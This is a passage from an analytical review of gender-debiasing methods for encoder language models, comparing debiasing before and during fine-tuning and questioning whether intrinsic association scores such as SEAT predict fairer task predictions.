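In the BiasBios column, the earlier and final tasks use different halves of the same dataset, so the effect of debiasing during the earlier task should carry over easily. This approach lowered the gap by 1.84 points compared with training on the final task only, but 1.24 of those points came from training on the other half of the data without debiasing. Debiasing accounted for the remaining 0.60, about one and a half standard errors over three runs. Debiasing during the final task lowered the gap by 4.22 points and reduced accuracy by less than half a point.

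The correction did even less for coreference. Training first on biographies widened the WinoBias gap, and debiasing that first stage reversed only about half of the increase. Another version, meant to reduce three kinds of bias at once, reduced the gap to 4.93, but five of its six runs failed to produce a usable coreference model.

Debiasing before fine-tuning carried over better in hate speech detection, where classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention a group such as Muslims. On one half of a hate speech dataset, the bias score was 21.5 with ordinary training, 17.7 after earlier training without debiasing and 10.0 after earlier training with it. Debiasing during the final task again worked best, with a score of 4.8. An early correction can therefore persist through fine-tuning, but the effect for gender was small and uncertain.

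Jin and colleagues tested whether freezing the encoder after the correction would preserve it, and got mixed results for hate speech and dialect bias. In one transfer between hate speech datasets, freezing reduced bias, but in the other it increased most measures of bias and lowered the F1 score from 56 to 47. They suggest that a frozen encoder limits what the classifier can use, so it relies on simple but misleading patterns.

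### Continuing pre-training on balanced text

A developer can continue the fill-in-the-blank training on text with both genders in equal numbers, instead of starting with another labelled task. Hossain and colleagues took news sentences that contain a gendered pronoun or name and one of 60 occupations, and added a copy of each with the gender swapped. They trained on fewer than 7,000 sentences per experiment for 200 epochs.

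Their bias score compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in 51 sentence templates about each occupation. For each occupation, it averages the base-2 logarithm of the ratio over the templates and takes the absolute value. It then averages these values over the occupations. In BERT-base, one pronoun was about 2.4 times as likely as the other for a typical occupation before debiasing, and about 1.06 times as likely afterwards.

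| Model | he/she | his/her | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 → 0.08 | 2.51 → 0.36 | 1.37 → 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 → 0.15 | 2.55 → 0.47 | 1.82 → 0.11 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.64, not debiased | 1.58, not debiased | – |
| ALBERT-base | 0.62, not debiased | 2.58, not debiased | – |

DistilBERT's scores also fell, though its training was less stable. Hossain and colleagues did not debias RoBERTa or ALBERT because those models split many occupation names into several tokens. This restriction seems unnecessary for pronouns, since a model can learn to predict "she" from the pieces of "engineer". Other researchers had already trained RoBERTa on swapped text about professions.

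The reductions are large, but the training sentences and the test use the same occupations and pronouns. Each column also comes from a separately trained model, so it is unclear whether the model with balanced "he" and "she" also has balanced "his" and "her". Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased models on SST-2 to check their accuracy but did not measure their bias again afterwards, so their results can't show whether the debiasing lasts after fine-tuning on a task.

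### The risk of forgetting

More pre-training on narrow text can make a model forget what it learned from its original data. Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained RoBERTa for another 100,000 steps on 6.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions and their gender-swapped copies. They compared updating all the parameters with GEEP, a method that freezes the existing model and learns only new input vectors for 303 professions. The new vectors start with random values, which discards the associations stored in the old ones, and they add only about 0.2% to the number of parameters.

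| Test | Original RoBERTa | All parameters | GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over eight GLUE tasks | 86.5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Winogender accuracy | 50.9 | 57.3 | 64.5 |

Winogender tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when one of the candidates has a stereotyped profession. GEEP scored highest on it and kept more of RoBERTa's general ability than full training did. Winogender accuracy is an indirect measure of bias, though. The original RoBERTa scored close to chance, so part of the gain may come from generally better coreference resolution.

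SST-2 accuracy barely changed even when CoLA collapsed, so the SST-2 check by Hossain and colleagues would probably have missed this kind of forgetting. But BERT may be less prone to it. Fatemi and colleagues trained BERT for only 10,000 steps, and its GLUE average fell from 82.0 to 81.3 with full training.

Full training on the same Wikipedia sentences without gender-swapped copies already lowered RoBERTa's GLUE average to 81.4, which accounts for about four fifths of the drop seen with the swapped copies. This suggests that the narrow text, rather than the gender swaps, caused most of the drop.

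GEEP's drop on CoLA is harder to explain. A sentence without any of the 303 professions goes through the same parameters as in the original model, yet the score fell by almost 14 points. Stopping early would have avoided much of the decline on GLUE. After 20,000 steps, GEEP scored 64.3 on Winogender, with a GLUE average of 85.9. The remaining 80,000 steps added 0.2 points on Winogender and lowered the GLUE average by 2.6.

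### Smaller models and another language

Removing bias from the original pre-training data would avoid this extra stage, but testing ideas on BERT takes more than 500 hours of GPU time per run. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) propose using BabyLMs, small models that learn from about 100 million words. A run with one of these takes roughly 30 hours.

To test whether it is a good stand-in, they applied the same debiasing methods to it and to BERT and compared the changes in bias and performance. The correlation was 0.98. This measure combines the two changes in the way that gives the closest match, and it tends to run high with so few methods, but 0.98 is still strong agreement.

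Trhlik and colleagues then pre-trained the small model on altered text. Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences reduced bias, while duplicating the same number of random sentences had little effect. A trained rewriter that changes references to race and gender worked better than simple swapping and slightly improved performance. The bias scores come from the models' word predictions, and they did not test whether the reductions last through fine-tuning, though doing so with such a small model would take little compute.

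Methods that work in English may also fail in another language. Galea and Borg tried four of them on BERTu, a Maltese version of BERT, and on mBERTu, a multilingual model further trained on Maltese. Word swapping worked best overall, lowering BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score from 55.4 to 49.2 and its SEAT average from 0.53 to 0.46. GuiDebias, which had lowered both scores for English BERT, left BERTu's almost unchanged.

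Even with the best method, 25.5% of a sample of 200 swapped Maltese sentences had grammatical errors, because the program didn't change other words to agree with the new gender. Galea and Borg did not test downstream tasks, where such errors might matter more.

### Hiding gender from the classifier

Some methods that act during fine-tuning change the encoder's output instead of the words. In *fairBERTs* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues train a small network, the generator, to compute a correction for each text and add it to the sentence embedding:

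fair embedding = original embedding + generator's correction

A second network predicts gender from the corrected embedding, and the generator learns to make that prediction fail while keeping the embedding useful for the task. Training also uses copies of the texts with swapped gender words.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Jigsaw's toxic-comment dataset and on Yelp reviews. They strongly skewed the training sets by gender. In the Jigsaw set, 87% of the toxic comments but only 16% of the harmless ones were about women. The test set was balanced by gender. The gap column gives the difference between genders in the true-positive rate, which is the share of one class that the model labels correctly.

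| Model on Jigsaw | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 93.3% | 0.082 |
| BERT, gender words masked in training and testing | 89.1% | 0.032 |
| BERT, fairBERTs without swapped copies | 92.9% | 0.022 |
| BERT, fairBERTs | 90.7% | 0.008 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 92.0% | 0.108 |
| RoBERTa, fairBERTs | 90.9% | 0.006 |

With 500 test comments per gender in each class, BERT's gap shrank from about 41 comments to four. This is a large improvement in the model's decisions, but the artificial skew had created an unusually strong link between gender and label for the method to remove. On Yelp, ordinary BERT had a gap of only 0.027, which fell to 0.011.

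The generator is partly reusable. When Li and colleagues added its corrections to an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, the gap on Jigsaw fell from 0.082 to 0.035 and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. This test used the same task, so it doesn't show that the corrections would work on a new one. The method also needs a gender label for every training text, which many datasets lack.

### Cost, reuse and fair comparisons

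| Method | Work for a new task | Extra data | Effect on task scores | Needs gender words in the task data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gender-balanced text | Large losses for RoBERTa, small for BERT | No |
| GEEP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gender-balanced text about professions | Smaller losses for RoBERTa | No |
| Debiasing on an earlier task | Ordinary fine-tuning | A labelled task with known genders | Little change in the gender tests | No |
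| Causal-Debias | Repeat the method | 183,060 outside sentences | Little change for BERT, loss on CoLA for RoBERTa | Gender or occupation words |
| fairBERTs | Repeat the method | Gender labels | Losses of 1 to 3 points on Jigsaw, none on Yelp | For the swapped copies |
| Gender-tuning | Repeat the method | None | No measurable loss | Yes |

Debiasing before fine-tuning saves computation only if enough tasks share the debiased model. GEEP's debiasing processed 25.6 million text sequences, in 100,000 steps with batches of 256. Fine-tuning on SST-2 for three epochs processes about 200,000 sequences, so GEEP's debiasing is equivalent to roughly 125 fine-tuning runs. The much smaller debiasing training by Hossain and colleagues is equivalent to six or seven.

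Gender-tuning takes less compute for a single task, but it can only perturb the gender words in the task data. If a company trains a classifier on complaints that never mention anyone's gender and later uses it on letters that do, gender-tuning would do nothing, while debiasing the model before fine-tuning might still help.

Jin and colleagues compared the two strategies most fairly, using the same model, data and debiasing method and repeating the runs. For gender, debiasing during fine-tuning on the final task worked clearly better. Qian and colleagues' comparison of fairtuning with FairBERTa also favored debiasing during fine-tuning, but only slightly.

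Fatemi and colleagues compared GEEP with full training on the same text, and Li and colleagues compared fairBERTs with other methods that act during fine-tuning. Those experiments are fair for their purposes, but they don't show whether it is better to debias before fine-tuning or during it. Zhou and colleagues' comparison does address this question, but its BERT baseline appears to come from another group.

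None of these papers includes Gender-tuning. A fair test would start from the same BERT and compare ordinary fine-tuning, Gender-tuning, Causal-Debias, and continued pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning, with several seeds for each. It would need to measure the final models' decisions as well as their SEAT scores.

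## Whether lower association scores mean fairer predictions

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues judged Gender-tuning by SEAT and by its scores on the three tasks. Neither measure compares how the trained classifiers treat men and women. The SEAT results are therefore evidence of fairer predictions only if lower association scores tend to accompany less bias on the tasks.

### Do association scores predict task-level bias?

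Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models to test whether lower association scores mean fairer predictions. They made many versions of two kinds of static word vectors, word2vec and fastText, some less biased than the original and some deliberately more biased. They scored each version with WEAT, then built a coreference system or a hate speech detector on it and measured the gender gap in that system's errors.

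They measured the gap in two ways. Equality of opportunity compares recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are right. Suppose a hiring classifier accepts 70 of 100 qualified women and 80 of 100 qualified men, along with 10 unqualified women and 20 unqualified men. Recall is 0.70 for women and 0.80 for men. Precision is 70/80, or 0.875, for women and 80/100, or 0.80, for men. Both gaps fit a classifier that sets a higher bar for women. (The formula for predictive parity in the paper's appendix actually compares false-positive rates, a third measure.)

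WEAT predicted the error gap in only a few settings. For coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. For English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship. WEAT and the recall gap rose together when the researchers moved the vectors directly, but went in opposite directions when they changed the training text. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, they found no positive correlation.

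Coreference probably did best because its test sentences, from WinoBias, use the same sort of career words as WEAT. A 2024 re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, ran WEAT on words from the task tests. The correlation became moderate to high for WinoBias but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system had an F1 gap of about 0.1.

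In the 2020 experiments, the word vectors stayed frozen while the system learned its task. Fine-tuning BERT changes all its parameters, so the link between association scores and fair predictions should be weaker still. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models whose word vectors depend on context. Intrinsic and extrinsic measures did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched measures and noisy test data. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, found only a weak correlation for masked language models. They attribute this to biases in the task's training examples and labels, which a model can learn no matter how neutral it was before.

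In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts instructions or examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They used eight LaMini models, which have 61 to 256 million parameters and were trained on the outputs of larger language models. They measured association with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and MBE, which compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. They measured task-level bias in question answering (BBQ), judging whether one sentence follows from another (BNLI), and coreference (WinoBias). Each table cell gives the correlation between an association score and task-level bias, first for fine-tuning and then for in-context learning.

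| Association score | Question answering | Sentence inference | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.34 |
| StereoSet | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| MBE | 0.10 / 0.29 | −0.02 / 0.35 | 0.12 / 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.25 means the association score accounts for about 6% of the variation in task-level bias. The correlations were higher with in-context learning than with fine-tuning in all nine cases. Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning leaving the models' parameters unchanged. They also found that debiasing through prompts altered the models' final vectors less than debiasing through fine-tuning.

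These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only eight models. With that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the 95% interval for the highest value, 0.44, runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. The nine cases also use the same eight models, so they aren't independent. The results are consistent with the earlier studies, but none of the models is BERT or RoBERTa and none of the scores is SEAT, so we can't determine from them how well SEAT predicts the behaviour of a gender-tuned BERT.

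The choice of text also affects whether an internal measure tracks task-level bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested an internal measure that had correlated strongly with task-level bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the paper computed the internal measure on WinoBias instead. This is a concern for SEAT, whose short template sentences have little in common with film reviews or Wikipedia questions.

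All these studies concern the people a text mentions. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) examines whether a model works equally well for different groups of people who write the texts. In the paper's thought experiment, southerners often use the word "northern" when they complain, and northerners never use it. Removing the word's negative association would make a sentiment classifier worse for southerners without affecting northerners. Cabello and colleagues also found no correlation between association scores and this kind of fairness in widely used language models. Gender-tuning changes only the gender words in a text, so there is little reason to expect it to help if a classifier misreads reviews written by women.

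### Several methods on the same benchmarks

Association scores are less convincing because they disagree about which debiasing methods work. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy tested five methods using three of these scores. The table gives their gender results for BERT. Stereotype scores closer to 50 are better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

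| BERT version | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.47 | 77.74 |
| CDA (word swapping) | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.10 | 77.52 |
| Extra dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.20 | 76.28 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.15 | 76.76 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.48 | 77.81 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.49 | – |

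INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats the process. It had the best bias scores but made BERT noticeably worse at predicting text. Sent-Debias improved all three bias scores with almost no loss in text prediction, but its gain on StereoSet was under one point. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a set of 262 sentence pairs, so its gain there is 13 pairs.

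Sent-Debias did much worse on GPT-2, a decoder. The SEAT score rose from 0.113 to 0.251, and perplexity more than doubled, from 30 to 65. The StereoSet score improved from 62.65 to 56.05, but a model that chose words at random would score a perfect 50, so some of that improvement may come from damage to the model.

Meade and colleagues consider Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved stereotype scores most consistently across gender, race and religion. It prompts the model to produce biased text, then lowers the probabilities of the words that the prompt makes more likely. It does not change the model's vectors and works only when the model is predicting words, so it cannot help with a film-review classifier.

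The debiased models' average GLUE scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed. If so, it could presumably relearn gender associations too. They did not test the fine-tuned models for task-level bias.

### What an average task score can hide

A stable GLUE average can also hide changes on sentences that involve gender, because most GLUE sentences don't. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, applied three debiasing methods to BERT during fine-tuning and scored sentences with feminine, masculine and occupation words as separate groups. The table gives the change in task score after word swapping.

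| Task | All examples | Feminine words | Masculine words | Occupation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| CoLA | −1.36 | −3.42 | −2.01 | −1.45 |
| QNLI | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.19 | −1.27 |

Across nine tasks and three methods, results were worse for examples with feminine words than overall in all 27 cases. Many of the gaps are tiny. On SST-2, for example, a loss of 0.81 points on 187 sentences amounts to one or two sentences. But the gaps all run in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance even though the cases overlap.

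The sorting of the sentences looks faulty. By the paper's count, 691 of the 872 SST-2 sentences and 5,371 of the 5,463 QNLI pairs contain a masculine word, but Qian and colleagues' rewriter found a gender reference to change in only about 10% and 18%, respectively. The program may have counted "he" inside "the" and "her" inside "other". If so, the feminine and masculine groups contain many irrelevant sentences, and the loss on sentences that do mention gender could be larger than the table shows.

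The same problem affects the claim that Gender-tuning preserves accuracy. On SST-2, BERT classified one more of the 872 sentences correctly with Gender-tuning. If about 86 of those sentences mention gender, it could have got five more of them wrong and six more of the others right, which would lower its accuracy on sentences that mention gender by almost six percentage points. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues don't report separate scores for those sentences.

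### Gender information removed or only hidden

Plenty of gender information can also remain when an association score is low. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two sets of debiased word vectors, one produced by Hard-Debias and the other called GN-GloVe. Gender-tuning reuses the word lists that Zhao and colleagues made for GN-GloVe. Both debiasing methods make words such as "nurse" roughly neutral along the line from "he" to "she".

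Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing, excluding words such as "mother", and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original masculine and feminine groups for 92.5% of the words with Hard-Debias and 85.6% with GN-GloVe, compared with about 50% by chance. They then trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original association for 88.9% of the test words with Hard-Debias and 96.5% with GN-GloVe.

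This happens because debiasing barely changes how close the neutral words are to one another. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays near "receptionist" and "caregiver". A CV classifier that learned to mark down one of these words could mark down the others too, even without pronouns. The test covers only strongly associated words in static vectors, so the percentages don't apply to BERT. But Gender-tuning is open to the same problem, because it varies words like "she" and leaves words like "receptionist" unchanged.

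For encoders, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a classifier can read a person's gender from each layer's vectors, using 396,347 online biographies. Their measure is compression. Recording the gender of 1,000 people takes 1,000 bits without any clues. If the vectors make the genders so predictable that 43 bits are enough, the compression is 1,000/43, or about 23. (The formula in the paper is the other way up, but its values only make sense this way.)

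In BERT and RoBERTa, gender was easiest to read from the last layer. Pre-training BERT-large on gender-swapped text from the start cut the last layer's compression from 23.1 to 12.0, while adding the swapped text after ordinary pre-training only reduced it to 20.3. For BERT-base, extra dropout after pre-training raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6, although the same model's CrowS-Pairs score improved slightly.

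High compression is a problem only if the classifier uses gender information when it should not. A biography usually reveals its subject's gender through pronouns, and a model that processes "she" should encode that the text is about a woman.

Ordinary fine-tuning removed far more gender information than most of the debiasing methods did. After BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned to predict occupations from the biographies, compression fell sharply, often below that of a network that started from random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the remaining bias may come from the new output layer. This would explain why correcting the encoder has so little effect on decisions, but they didn't measure these models' decisions. The output layer can also use only what the vectors contain, so if its decisions are biased, the vectors must still contain some trace of gender.

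### Losing gender knowledge that the model needs

Some sentences do determine a person's gender, and a good model should use it. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, built a test of 2,506 sentences that checks for both neutrality and knowledge. "The teacher said that ___ would be late" is the neutral kind, and "My sister said that ___ would be late" is the specific kind (both examples are invented). For each sentence, the test takes the gap between the model's most likely masculine word and its most likely feminine word:

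neutral score = 100 × (1 − average gap), over the 1,522 neutral sentences

specific score = 100 × average gap, over the 984 specific sentences

If a model gives "he" 0.5 and "she" 0.2 in the first example, the gap of 0.3 contributes 70 to the neutral score. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low. A human annotator scored 93.85.

| Model | Specific | Neutral | Combined |
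|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 |
| BERT-base, CDA | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 |
| BERT-base, extra dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 |
| BERT-base, Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.99 | 73.38 | 64.78 |
| RoBERTa-base, CDA | 32.77 | 82.58 | 46.92 |
| RoBERTa-base, extra dropout | 57.27 | 78.90 | 66.37 |

Word swapping made both models more neutral but lowered their specific scores by over 40%. Auto-Debias had the lowest SEAT score before fine-tuning in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. It ranked best in the table on neutrality, but it lowered the specific score by about three quarters.

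BERT with word swapping still ranked a gendered word first in 71% of the specific sentences, down from 80% before. The main change was that its probabilities for male and female words moved closer together. The specific score is also flawed because it ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that gave "he" a much higher probability than "she" for the sister would score well.

Nobody appears to have run this test on Gender-tuning. Its perturbation loss rewards restoring the original word, which might preserve the model's knowledge of gender, but training the classifier on "he" and "she" interchangeably might weaken it. Losing that knowledge would hardly matter for classifying film reviews, but it would harm a system that has to work out whom "she" refers to.

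### The case for association scores

Zakizadeh and colleagues defend measuring bias in the model itself. A bias score from one task depends on that task's training data, so it is hard to tell whether the bias comes from that data or from the encoder. An association score needs no task or labels, so a developer can compute SEAT from a few hundred short sentences before deciding what the encoder is for. A high score is a reason to examine the model more closely before releasing it.

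When the vectors directly determine the result, as on the job site that ranks CVs by their closeness to an advertisement, a skewed association directly skews the ranking. To measure this, SEAT would still have to use sentences like those the site handles, for the reasons *Choose Your Lenses* gives.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure before and after prompting language models to do a task, and found that bias from pre-training can transfer to the task. This supports the view that some of the weak correlations come from comparing unlike measures. But the study concerns prompted decoders, whose parameters don't change as they do in fine-tuning.

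Task-level tests can also give conflicting results. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audits of model outputs to ten leading models, and the audits ranked the models differently by bias. A developer who replaces SEAT with a task-level test therefore needs one that resembles the decision the classifier will make.

### A test for a perturbation-trained classifier

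A fair test of Gender-tuning would compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on a task where gender bias could plausibly do harm, such as predicting occupations from the biographies above. Both methods would train BERT on the same data.

The first part uses pairs of texts that differ only in gender, as Qian and colleagues' fairscore does. People or fixed rules should write the pairs, not the model that altered the training data, and someone should check that both versions have the same right answer. Suppose a classifier identifies surgeons in 2,000 such pairs. It labels only the man a surgeon in 30 pairs and only the woman in 14. The answer therefore changes in 2.2% of the pairs, and men have a net advantage of 16 pairs, or 0.8 percentage points.

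A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove equal treatment, since the test may be too small to detect one. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoided this problem in a study of social class by deciding in advance that effects under 0.10 standard deviations would count as negligible. Eight current language models judged identical applications under upper-class and common Chilean surnames. Seven clearly associated the upper-class surnames with higher status. Yet of all eight, five treated the two groups equivalently by this standard, and the other three showed no consistent favouritism. In the surgeon example, the 90% interval for the advantage runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the classifier would pass if the limit were two points but fail if it were one.

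Paired texts can miss a bias that works through other words. If a classifier ignores pronouns but marks down anyone who mentions netball, swapping "she" for "he" changes nothing. The second part of the test therefore compares recall and false-positive rates for real women and men in each occupation. With recall near 90%, about 1,800 people of each gender are needed to bring the standard error of the gap down to one point. On SST-2's evaluation set, with perhaps 43 sentences per gender, the standard error would be about six points, so even a breakdown by gender in the published Gender-tuning experiments would have been too imprecise to answer this question.

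Each method also needs several training runs. The 2024 re-analysis of static vectors trained its unmodified systems ten times to get error bars, and ten is a reasonable number here too. If the recall gap has a standard deviation of one point across runs, ten runs of each method give a standard error of about 0.45 points for the difference between them. With a single run of each, the standard error is 1.4 points, so random variation could hide a modest improvement or produce the appearance of one.

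Finally, the test should include gender cues that the method never altered. A simple way is to train with half of the gender-word list and write the test pairs with the other half. The test should also include given names and words such as "beard". If the gap in predictions closes for "she" but not for "Emma", the classifier has only learned to ignore the words on the list, and its predictions for a CV with a woman's name at the top would be no fairer than before.
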